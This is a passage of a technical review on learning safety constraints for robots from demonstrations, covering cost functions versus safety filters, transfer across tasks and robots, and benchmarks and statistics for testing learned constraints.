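Formulas generated all the preferences in the robot experiments, and the simulated people all agreed about what was unsafe. Real people disagree and make mistakes. When Lin and Brown randomly reversed some of the preferences, the agents became less safe but earned almost as much reward, so monitoring only the reward would not have revealed the problem.

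## Enforcing the constraint on a new task or robot

An engineer can apply a learned constraint to a new task by using it as the cost function when training a new policy, or by leaving an existing policy unchanged and using the constraint to filter its actions.

### As a cost or as a filter

Training under a learned cost requires a limit on the total cost, a constrained learning algorithm and somewhere to practise, usually a simulator, because early policies violate the constraint. The engineer has to repeat the training for every new task. But the cost only has to mark the harm itself, because the agent learns during training which earlier actions lead to it. For example, a cost on the water alone is enough to teach the heavy robot not to enter (2,3) heading right.

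A filter works with any policy, including a human operator, and a new task needs no retraining. The filter must intervene while the robot can still avoid the harm, so its score must account for future harm. It also needs a safe action to substitute for the unsafe one, and enough computing power to check every step at runtime.

In states that no demonstration covers, the learned score is a guess. A guess that is too low does more damage in training than in a filter, because training steers the agent toward any shortcut wrongly scored as safe. A finished policy does not search for such errors, so it enters a state that the filter wrongly permits only if its own route leads there. If the guess is too high, a policy trained under it takes a long detour or fails at the task, which the engineer can notice before deploying the robot. A filter with the same error interrupts the robot at work, and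 its substitute actions may carry the robot even further from the demonstrated states.

### States from which failure is inevitable

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $b$ metres per second every second. It needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. At 20 metres per second with $b=8$, that is 25 metres. The failure is touching the wall, but a car 20 metres away at this speed will hit it whatever the driver does. Control engineers call the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failures themselves, the backward reachable tube.

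A careful driver's recordings never contain a state in the tube, so they cannot show whether the rule is "do not touch the wall" or "do not enter the tube". Qadri and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same under both rules. A policy that enters the tube cannot avoid touching the wall, so avoiding the wall requires staying out of the tube. Staying out of the tube is also enough to avoid the wall, because the tube includes the wall.

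Their proof that an idealised form of constraint learning recovers the whole tube needs only one round of training. The algorithm trains a policy with no constraint and fits a classifier to tell this policy's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

where $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ measure how often the unconstrained policy and the expert visit the state. The expert never visits the tube, so the score there is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite, but only because the proof assumes that the expert acts randomly enough to visit every safe state sometimes. A real driver does not, and the classifier would also give an infinite score to any safe place the driver never went. Demonstrations of many tasks make the assumption easier to meet, because only their combined visits have to cover the safe states.

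Qadri and colleagues checked the result on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle despite a disturbance. One car could change its speed and heading about twice as fast as the other. They used the multi-task learning method of Kim and colleagues, with about 200 demonstrations for each car, and also calculated the true tubes numerically. The learned region resembled the true tube for both cars and was larger for the less agile one. For the agile car, the tube was little more than the obstacle itself. Experiments in this field mostly use agile robots, which may be why researchers had assumed they were recovering only the failures.

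As with the heavy and light robots on the wet floor, a rule learned from one car may not suit another. A second car with $b=4$ needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a rule learned from it makes the car with better brakes start braking twice as far from the wall as necessary. A rule learned from the car with better brakes can be unsafe for the second car, depending on how the engineer uses it. A filter that checks only the next moment would let the second car continue at full speed until it was 25 metres from the wall, and the car would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second. The same rule does no harm as a cost in training, because the agent learns that being 40 metres away at full speed always leads to the forbidden region, so it learns to brake at 50.

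Qadri and colleagues agree that a rule from a very agile machine is safe to use when training a less agile one. They argue that a rule from a moderately agile machine would make a sluggish one too cautious, but this seems to contradict their assumption that the sluggish machine's tube contains the other machine's tube. Any safe policy for the sluggish machine already stays out of its own tube, so the transferred rule doesn't restrict it further. The same is true of the two cars. Only transfer to a more agile machine should cause over-caution in training, though the researchers did not test any of these transfers experimentally.

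They suggest learning a separate rule from each of several machines and forbidding only the states that all the rules forbid. With the two cars, only the smaller tube would remain forbidden, and adding a car with even better brakes would shrink it further toward the wall. The combined rule would work well as a cost function for training almost any car, but it would be a poor filter for most of them.

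### Transferring a cost or a reward correction

A penalty learned as part of a reward has a fixed size, so a larger reward on a new task can outweigh it. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this happens. It calls the penalty a reward correction, which makes the expert's behaviour optimal when added to the known reward, and compares transferring this correction with transferring a cost function.

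In one example, a goal is worth 10 and the shortest route to it goes through a forbidden cell, which has a correction of −3. At the cell before the forbidden one, going straight on has a value of 1.9 and turning aside 2.4, so the agent turns aside. In a new environment, the goal is worth 20, and in some cells 30 per cent of moves go in a random direction. Going straight on now has a value of 6.8 and turning aside about 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell.

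A cost with a limit of zero avoids this problem. If a step has a positive cost, any policy that might take it exceeds the limit, however large the reward. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned cost therefore keeps the agent from certain dangerous steps in the new environment. The guarantee covers only steps that would earn more than the expert's own choice in both the old and new environments. It would not cover driving through the water in the corner task on the wet floor, because that earns no more than going round it.

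The guarantee also fails when the limit is positive. Suppose a shortcut enters a forbidden cell with a true cost of 1, and the limit is 0.8. The expert avoids the shortcut, and a learned cost of 0.85 fits this behaviour as well as the true cost does. In a new environment, the robot slips sideways on 10 per cent of attempts and misses the cell. The shortcut's expected learned cost is now 0.765, so it is allowed, even though its true expected cost of 0.9 is over the limit. Changing only the reward does not change a policy's expected cost, so a cost still transfers to a new reward better than a correction does.

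The experiments used four grids of 7 by 7 cells. In the new environments, the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the share of random moves rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Agents using the transferred corrections broke the constraints, while those using the transferred costs stopped breaking them during training and earned about as much as the expert. Another test on the first grid, with a small positive limit, changed only the reward. The correction was safe for rewards up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6, while the cost was safe up to 2, the highest value tested. On a simulated HalfCheetah robot, the cost transferred better than the correction, which became unsafe when the reward was raised by 10 per cent and noise was added to the observations.

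Corrections are easier to learn than costs. In the analysis by Yue and colleagues, the number of samples guaranteed to be enough is larger for a cost than for a correction by a factor of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This factor is about 11 for the discount factor of 0.7 in the grid experiments and 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99. These sample numbers are upper bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller.

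### The case for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued that the extra complexity of constraint learning is unnecessary. The usual method solves three nested problems: choosing a cost $c$, choosing its weight $\lambda$ and training a policy on $r-\lambda c$. If any positive multiple of a candidate cost is also a candidate, the learner can choose the product $\lambda c$ directly, without searching for a weight. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

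They tested this on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on position. A basic version had fewer violations than a standard constrained method on most measures. An improved version also earned significantly more reward before the first violation. It kept the learned cost near zero on the expert's steps, estimated future reward and future cost with separate networks, and regularly reset the last layer of some networks. They tuned only one setting for each robot, whereas earlier methods needed many. Some of the improvement may come from the training algorithm, because they used SAC while the constrained method used PPO. They do not conclude that the simpler approach is always better.

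The HalfCheetah experiments included recordings in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the expert's runs were unsafe. Both the improved version and the constrained method kept violations near zero. The improved version earned a higher average reward in all three cases, though the difference was statistically significant only at 20 per cent.

Hugessen and colleagues say their approach does not make a constraint less transferable, because an engineer can treat the learned term as a cost on the new task and find a new weight for it. This does not conflict with the results of Yue and colleagues, who transferred the correction without rescaling it. However, the main experiments in both papers do not test learning a correction efficiently and then rescaling it for a new task. This could work only if the learned term behaves like a cost. A general reward correction can be positive in some states, which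 would encourage the agent to visit them whatever positive weight is used. Hugessen and colleagues discourage such values during learning partly for this reason.

### Rules from a decision tree

Few experiments change the task and the robot separately. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, did this with rules that people can read. The trees are "one-class" because they learn from safe examples alone. The method works as follows:

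1. Pool all the steps in the expert's runs and describe each one by a list of features.
2. For each feature, estimate how densely the steps are spread along its range, and divide the range into intervals around the clusters.
3. Split the data on the feature that gives the cleanest division, and repeat within each interval up to a chosen depth. The result is a set of boxes that contain the expert's behaviour.
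4. Write everything outside the boxes as a logical formula, and give a cost of 1 to any step that satisfies it.

A standard constrained algorithm trains an agent under this cost. The method can then shorten the formula by deleting rules that the agent rarely broke in training, on the grounds that a true constraint should make a high reward harder to earn. This makes the formula easier to read but could harm transfer, because a rule that never matters on one task may be essential on another.

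The experiments used two simulated robots, Point and Car, and two tasks. In Goal, the robot had to reach a location while avoiding hazards. In Push, it had to push a box to the location. The 20 features were the robot's speed and acceleration in two directions and its closeness to hazards in 16 directions. The table shows the average reward and true cost for each combination, with the reward first. Higher rewards and lower costs are better.

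| Rules learned from | Used on Point, Goal | Used on Point, Push | Used on Car, Goal | Used on Car, Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 | 4.9 / 35.1 | 0.7 / 47.4 |
| Point, Push | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 | 0.1 / 6.5 | 0.4 / 18.7 |
| Car, Goal | 12.2 / 41.0 | 0.9 / 50.3 | 15.1 / 33.7 | 0.7 / 48.7 |
| Car, Push | 0.1 / 13.9 | 0.5 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 14.4 | 0.5 / 24.6 |

Changing the task did more harm on average than changing the robot. With rules from Push, the Point robot was very safe on Goal but earned almost no reward, because the rules kept it from reaching the goal. With rules from Goal, its safety cost on Push doubled. The effect of changing the robot was uneven. With the Car's rules for Goal, the Point robot kept most of its reward, though its cost rose by almost half, but the Car lost two-thirds of its reward with the Point robot's rules. Rewards on Push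 were below 1 in every case, even with rules from the same robot and task, so we can't learn much about transfer from them.

Baert and colleagues explain that the Push runs produced stricter rules than the Goal runs. The tree learns the range of the expert's behavior, which depends on the task as well as the hazards. For example, the rules for the Point robot on Goal limit speed and acceleration, although the danger comes only from the hazards. A robot pushing a box probably moves in a narrower range of ways, so the tree forbids more. The features that describe hazards mean much the same on both robots, which helps explain why changing the robot was often less harmful than changing the task.

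The same weakness appears in rules learned from recordings of German motorway traffic. Agents that followed these rules had fewer collisions and left the road less often than agents with a hand-written penalty. But one rule sets a minimum speed of 20.67 metres per second, about 74 kilometres per hour, so a car that followed it could not slow down to join a queue of traffic.

### A critic that learns from falls

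A safety critic is a network that estimates whether an action will lead to failure later. Unlike the learned rules described so far, safety critics are designed to predict what will happen next on a new robot. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained one from the agent's own failures instead of demonstrations. Its method, SQRL, needs a label for each state that marks only whether a failure has happened, such as a robot falling over or dropping an object.

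The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm. If $I(s)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the critic learns to satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The result is a discounted probability of failure. On the new task, the agent samples several actions, discards those whose value is above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none are left, it takes the safest. The critic also serves as a cost, because training penalises the policy for proposing risky actions.

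The discount factor determines how far ahead the critic can detect danger. With a factor of 0.7, a guaranteed fall nine steps away has a value of only 0.04, so a threshold of 0.05 would let the robot continue. The critic's estimate also depends on how the agent behaves later. If the critic learned from a reckless agent's runs, it would rate even careful actions as dangerous because falls often followed them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it on runs in which it is already blocking risky actions.

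In the simplest test, an agent had to reach a goal either by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by going around them. It fell into the lava on about 1 per cent of runs while learning. It went around the lava with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second then learned to walk at 0.4, and fell in about 5 per cent of its runs, about a third as often as without the critic. A robot hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but an agent without the critic was better at the task.

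In each case, the new task was a harder or altered version of the first. That matters because the safety proof assumes the practice data cover every state and action the agent meets on the new task. It also assumes the critic is exactly right. The researchers leave the problem of unfamiliar states to future work.

### Filters that use camera images

It's easy to detect a fall in a simulator, but harder to detect that a robot has spilled the contents of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for such cases from labelled camera images. In their main experiment, a robot arm handled an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 runs in which a person lifted the bag without spilling, and 150 runs in which the person spilled Skittles. They then hand-labelled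 the images that showed a spill.

The design has three learned parts. A world model compresses the images into a list of numbers, $z$, and predicts how the list will change after an action. A classifier gives the list a score $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the image shows a failure. Finally, a critic and a safe policy train inside the world model's predictions, so they cause no further spills. The critic's value satisfies

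$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted result of action $a$. If every action leads to a failure, the value is negative even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The method therefore needs labels only for the failures and works out the backward reachable tube for this robot itself. During operation, the safe policy takes over when the value of the predicted next state falls below a small threshold.

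In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking either of them over. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28 of one run, when the blocks had fallen. The critic detected it at step 14, when they had just begun to tip. Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with the unfiltered policy and with their own version of the SQRL critic, in 50 runs each:

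| Filter | Safe success | Block knocked over | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 28 and 20 per cent is only four runs out of 50. The latent filter's more convincing advantage is that it reached its lowest failure rate while still letting the robot do the job, whereas the stricter SQRL threshold left the robot unable to do it.

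On the real arm, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 per cent for a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The robot still spilled something in about a quarter of the 15 runs, but it usually lost less than 5 per cent of the sweets, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85 per cent. The filter did not hinder a good policy, and it slowed a human operator's risky movements without retraining. This is good evidence that one filter can protect different policies, although they all handled a bag with the same robot.

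The world model limits how good the filter can be. In a test with a simulated car, the researchers trained the model only on runs that went straight or turned left. The filter was then too cautious, treating states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. If the training runs had instead left out a dangerous manoeuvre, the model could have wrongly predicted that the manoeuvre was harmless.

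### Changing the rule or the robot

A filter that learns one rule must be retrained when the rule changes. Language-conditioned filters, which appeared in August 2026, are meant to avoid this. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes them as sharing one critic and one safe policy across several constraints stated in words. This is meant to handle a change of rule, but it does not make the filter suitable for a different robot.

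CrossSafe, published in September 2026, enforces the same rule on different two-armed robots, which is that they must not hit an obstacle. The simulator calculates the distance between the obstacle and the robot or anything it is holding, and this distance serves as the failure signal, so nobody has to label runs. The filter starts from 20 ordinary runs for each robot and task, some of which include collisions, and then trains by trial and error.

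Two robots can move their hands along the same path while their elbows go to different places, so the filter must account for the shape of the whole arm. A fixed, pretrained network turns camera images and a description of the robot into a separate list of numbers for each moving part. CrossSafe adds each part's speed and its distance and direction from nearby objects. The critic scores every part and combines the scores into one that is close to the lowest, so it can handle arms with different numbers of joints. If the combined score is negative, the safe policy moves the joints in place of the original controller, which then plans again from the new position.

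Tabbara and colleagues used five robots and five tasks in a simulator. They trained the filter on four robots and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each robot as the test robot. The obstacle always stood on the robot's planned path, and the original controller ignored it. The table shows the share of runs with a collision.

| Robot | No filter | Filter, robot in training | Filter, robot unseen | Tasks improved when unseen |
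|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 5 of 5 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 5 of 5 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% | 4 of 5 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% | 4 of 5 |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% | 1 of 5 |

On unseen robots, the filter lowered the collision rate in 19 of the 25 robot-task combinations, and the average rate fell from 64.1 to 49.8 per cent. Average contact force also fell, from 180 to 103 newtons. The Franka-Panda is the hardest test because its arms have seven joints each, while those of the other robots have six. Three simpler versions of the filter, without the added speeds, the spatial information or both, raised the collision rate on this robot.

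When the Piper was left out of training, it had 11 more collisions in 250 runs with the filter than without it. This could be chance, but the filter worked well on the Piper when training included it. Two other robots had fewer collisions when they were left out of training than when they were included. Each result for an unseen robot comes from a single trained filter, so some of these differences are probably due to luck in training.

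Training on more robots seemed to reduce collisions. Filters trained on one robot had an average collision rate of 54.4 per cent on the others, compared with 49.8 per cent for those trained on four. But nearly half of the runs on unseen robots still ended in a collision, and the task completion rate fell from 32.2 to 29.4 per cent. The "unseen" robots may also have appeared in the pretrained network's training data.

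CrossSafe has not yet controlled a physical robot. Each check takes about 73 milliseconds on the researchers' graphics processor, but a controller making 25 decisions per second has only 40 milliseconds for each. This delay is workable in a simulator, which can pause until the check finishes, but not on a moving arm. Tabbara and colleagues also describe Any-Body Guard, which calculates a safe region for each robot at run time from its dimensions and joints. It requires no training and, unlike CrossSafe, gives a probabilistic guarantee of safety.

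## Testing a learned constraint

To find out where a learned constraint still works, a researcher can freeze it and change one part of the problem at a time:

1. Keep the task, environment and robot from the demonstrations. Success on several tasks, each with its own recordings, shows that the method is task-agnostic in the weakest sense.
2. Change only the reward, for example by moving the goal. Success supports the stronger claim that the constraint itself stays correct on new tasks.
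3. Change only the dynamics, for example by making the floor slippery or the robot heavier. Success supports the most demanding claim, though only for the kinds of change in the test.
4. Change the robot. This is a harder test of the same claim, because a new body can change both what the robot senses and which situations it can escape from.

Each step needs two reference agents, one given the true cost and one with no safety constraint. If the agent with the true cost also fails, the task is too hard to be a good test of the learned constraint. If the agent with no constraint never breaks the safety rule, a lack of violations under the learned constraint isn't evidence that the constraint works.

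On the wet floor, a good set of new errands for step 2 would include the trip from (3,5) to (3,1), whose shortest route goes through the water, to check whether the learned constraint is missing a prohibition there. It would also include an errand whose shortest route crosses dry cells that no demonstrator entered, to check whether the constraint needlessly prohibits them.

For step 3, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides simulated robots with repeatable disturbances to the controls, the sensor readings and the robot's inertia. A safety filter may need rebuilding at this step, because one filter can serve any number of tasks, but only while the dynamics and the set of failures stay the same (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*).

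### What to measure

Let $C_i$ be the total true cost of test run $i$, which the learner never sees. Over $N$ runs,

$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{\text{number of runs with } C_i>0}{N},\qquad \text{mean true cost}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i .$$

These two measures can give very different impressions. If one run in 100 has 1,000 unsafe steps and the others have none, the mean cost is 10, well within the limit of 25 that many experiments use.

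Some papers report the share of unsafe steps instead of the share of runs with an unsafe step, which gives much smaller numbers. If one step in 1,000 is unsafe and the unsafe steps are independent, 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs contain at least one.

Overlap, the score from the CF-KKT maze tests, compares the learned unsafe region $\hat U$ with the true one, $U$:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|\hat U\cap U|}{|\hat U\cup U|}.$$

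The researcher has to specify whether $U$ contains only failures or also states from which failure is inevitable. The cut-off that turns scores into a region also matters. Zhang and colleagues fixed theirs in advance.

A filter's intervention rate is the share of steps on which it changes the proposed action. A high rate is not necessarily a fault, because a policy that often proposes unsafe actions needs frequent correction. The ideal filter that Oh and colleagues define leaves an action alone whenever the robot could still stay safe forever afterwards. Researchers should therefore count interventions on such actions separately.

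The earlier rule, which forbids the ten cells that none of the three demonstrators entered, shows why one measure is not enough. The forbidden cells include the water, so a robot that obeys the rule never commits a violation. But only one of the ten cells is wet, so the overlap is 0.1. The robot also needs 8 steps to go from (2,1) to (4,1), when 2 would be enough.

A rule with a high overlap can have the opposite problem. Suppose the water covered the four cells from (3,1) to (3,4), and the learned rule missed only (3,1). The overlap would be 0.75, but a robot sent from (2,1) to (4,1) would drive through (3,1) every time, because the dry route takes ten steps.

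### Safe because it does nothing

An agent that stands still usually violates no safety constraints. With one of DEFENDER's filters, the hopping robot never crashed because it hardly moved, and CoCoRL's car sometimes stayed safe by waiting before the junction. This also happens when the true cost is known. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used eight constrained algorithms to train a simulated four-legged robot to reach a series of goals. Three of the algorithms had zero cost, but two of those earned no reward and the third earned 5 per cent of an unconstrained agent's reward.

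Oh and colleagues built a filter that simulates each proposed action, followed by a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can then stop safely. In five training runs on each of two tasks, the filter prevented every violation, and the agents earned at least as much reward as those trained without it. The researchers gave the filter the true definition of failure, so the result sets a target for learned constraints but doesn't show that they can reach it.

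### The main benchmarks

Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of simulated robots and tasks, such as reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing a box and moving in a circle. Depending on the task, the agent incurs a cost for entering a hazardous area, touching a pillar, touching or moving a fragile vase, crossing a wall, running into moving objects, or going too fast. Safety-Gymnasium is designed for agents that receive this cost, so to test constraint learning, researchers withhold it from the learner and use it for scoring.

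The simulator can calculate all of these costs from positions, contacts and speeds, so scoring is exact. But an engineer could also write down rules of this kind. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite leaves out constraints that arise when people and machines work together, and that results may not carry over to complex real applications.

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides stored data for learning, with a cost and a reward recorded at every step. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the collection as 38 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a second robot suite that includes drones, and a driving simulator.

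*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual scoring method. Researchers test each method with three cost limits and three random seeds, and call an agent safe if its cost is below the limit. The limits for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks are 20, 40 and 80, so an agent with a mean cost of 79 counts as safe under the limit of 80.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for inferring constraints from safe runs. Five simulated robots must not cross a hidden line, such as a position of −3. In a highway simulator based on recordings of German traffic, the hidden rule is a top speed of 40 metres per second or a gap of at least 20 metres. The later survey by Liu and colleagues lists ten robot constraints, including limits on walking speed, thigh angle and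 how fast a leg turns.

The benchmark compares four methods. GACL adds a penalty from an imitation-style classifier to the reward, and BC2L uses a classifier as the constraint. MECL is the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues, and VICRL extends it by learning a range of plausible scores for each step instead of a single score. The table shows the violation rate, followed by the "feasible reward", the reward an agent collects before its first violation.

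| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% / 3,480 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% / 7,210 | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 100% / 0.9 | 58% / 5.7 | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 |
| Walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 141 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
| Highway, speed | 14% / −19.3 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
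| Highway, gap | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

No method was best throughout. GACL committed no violations on the Walker but earned less than a quarter of MECL's reward. On the highway, it broke the hidden rules least often, but its car left the road far more often than the other methods' cars did. The violation rate didn't reflect this because it counted only violations of the hidden rules.

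Feasible reward is also misleading when rewards are negative. On the wet floor, a robot that drives into the water on its second step has collected only −1 by then, so it scores higher than a robot that crosses safely and collects −6.

The benchmark also includes four grids of 7 by 7 cells, where the learned region is easy to see. Most methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the regions they learned differed greatly from the true ones and were usually too large. Good behaviour on the original task is therefore weak evidence that the learned constraint is correct.

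In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the robots' movements, and the methods kept working until the noise became large. But the methods learned their constraints in the noisy environment, so this was a harder version of step 1, not a test of transfer to new dynamics.

### SafeQIL, a test with human drivers

In most of these experiments, software produces the demonstrations. For *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), Papadopoulos and Vouros instead recorded people steering simulated robots by keyboard on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They collected 40 runs per task, with no violations, and know of no earlier public set of human demonstrations for that suite.

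Their method, SafeQIL, does not produce a separate constraint. It changes how the SAC algorithm estimates the value of an action. A classifier, trained alongside the policy, gives each state $s$ a probability $\phi(s)$ of coming from the demonstrations. For states the agent visits, the training terms together act like a reward of

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\ln\phi(s).$$

If the task reward is 1, a familiar state with $\phi=0.9$ yields 0.89 and an unfamiliar one with $\phi=0.1$ yields −1.97. The agent can still recover, because it earns the task reward again once it returns to familiar states.

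SafeQIL also limits the value of actions in unfamiliar states. It finds the most similar demonstrated state and lowers the estimate if it exceeds the value of the person's action in that state. (The published formula selects the state with the lowest similarity, which is presumably a misprint.) Another term trains the value estimates directly on the human runs.

The classifier measures how familiar a state is rather than how dangerous it is, so SafeQIL also penalises safe states that no demonstrator visited. Because SafeQIL produces a policy for one reward, the experiment covers only step 1.

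In the first two tasks, a simple robot called Point had to reach goals among hazards and circle within boundaries. In the other two, a car had to press buttons and push a box. The researchers trained each method with three random seeds and tested each trained agent for 40 episodes. They compared SafeQIL with VICRL, two configurations of Anwar and colleagues' ICRL method, and SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations without using the task reward. The table gives mean reward, then mean true cost.

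| Driver | Point, goals | Point, circle | Car, buttons | Car, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
| SAC, no constraint | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −0.6 / 57.2 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −9.1 / 55.8 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 0.8 / 88.0 |
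| ICRL, configuration 1 | 23.2 / 62.6 | 28.4 / 177.9 | 0.3 / 222.0 | 0.0 / 203.1 |
| ICRL, configuration 2 | −0.5 / 42.8 | 8.2 / 34.1 | −15.8 / 145.9 | 1.2 / 178.8 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30 to 93 per cent lower than the unconstrained agent's. But every learned policy broke the rules on every task, although the human demonstrators never did. SafeQIL's reward was negative on both car tasks, so it did not learn to do either one. On the task with the box, the demonstrators earned five times as much reward as the unconstrained agent, so it was possible to do the task well without breaking the rules.

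The box task also makes it harder to infer constraints in the usual way, from the demonstrator's detours, because an agent that earns far less than the demonstrator will rarely find a run that earns more.

The study includes no agent trained with the true cost, but Ji and colleagues trained such agents on two of the same tasks, with a cost limit of 25. On Point's goal task, one with a mean cost of about 23 earned 72 per cent of an unconstrained agent's reward, while SafeQIL earned 19 per cent at a higher cost. On the button task, none of the eight constrained algorithms earned more than 8 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their agents differently, but it suggests that SafeQIL's low reward is stronger evidence of a weakness in the method on the goal task than on the button task.

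Papadopoulos and Vouros chose the best method on each task mainly by dividing the percentage fall in cost by the percentage fall in reward, both relative to unconstrained SAC. SafeQIL had the highest score on the goal task, 0.38, and scored 0.64 on the button task, just behind SAC-GAIL's 0.68. But a robot that never moved would earn no reward and, if nothing ran into it, incur no cost. Both falls would be 100%, giving it a score of 1, higher than any method's on either task.

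More demonstrations did not reliably help. With 320 human runs instead of 40, SafeQIL's cost rose from 34.2 to 43.9 on the goal task and from 57.2 to 77.3 on the box task. With 160 runs, the goal task's cost was unchanged and its reward doubled, but the box task's cost rose to 100.1. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the drivers changed their habits over several days of recording, so that similar situations came with conflicting actions. If they are right, this problem would not show up in tests with software demonstrators, because a fixed policy stays the same throughout recording. With only three seeds, some of the variation in the results could also be chance.

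### How many test runs are enough?

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The test rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5 per cent, which means any rate above

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 40 clean episodes, the number in the SafeQIL protocol, this gives an upper bound of 7.2 per cent on the violation rate. An agent that violates the constraint in 2 per cent of episodes would complete almost half of such tests without a violation. If one of the 40 episodes contains a violation, the bound rises to about 11 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean episodes, or 50 hours of testing if each lasts a minute.

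Comparing two methods also takes many runs. If the violation rate is 28 per cent with one method and 20 per cent with the other, a study needs about 450 runs per method to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

These figures describe a single trained policy. Training again with another random seed can produce a much worse one, and you can't detect this by running more episodes with the same policy. If all three seeds tested give safe policies, the same formula rules out only failure rates above 63 per cent for the training procedure, or above 45 per cent if all five of five do. On the button task, SafeQIL's mean cost was 70 with a standard deviation of 73 across seeds, so a fourth seed could have changed the result considerably.

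Like the earlier bound on labelled runs, the formula also assumes that test conditions match those in use.

### Weaknesses of current tests

In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the expert is an agent trained on the true cost, and the researchers discard its unsafe runs except in experiments on flawed demonstrations. Most of the tested methods then train their own policies with the same algorithm as the expert. The demonstrator is therefore consistent and makes the kinds of choices the learner expects. VICRL had few violations on three of the benchmark's five robots, but with human demonstrations on Point's goal task, it had a higher cost than an agent with no constraint. The tasks also differ, so the human demonstrators may not be the only reason for the higher cost.

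The true cost can also influence a method through the choice of its settings. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned one setting per task for each method to improve the balance of reward and true cost. This treats the methods alike, but an engineer who doesn't know the constraint could not do it. It also makes the results look better than they are. They tried eight values for ICRL and VICRL. If eight settings are equally good and the measurements vary at random, the best result will look about 1.4 standard deviations better than average. A fair alternative is to tune on a small set of labelled runs, count those labels as part of the method's data, and report results from fresh episodes.

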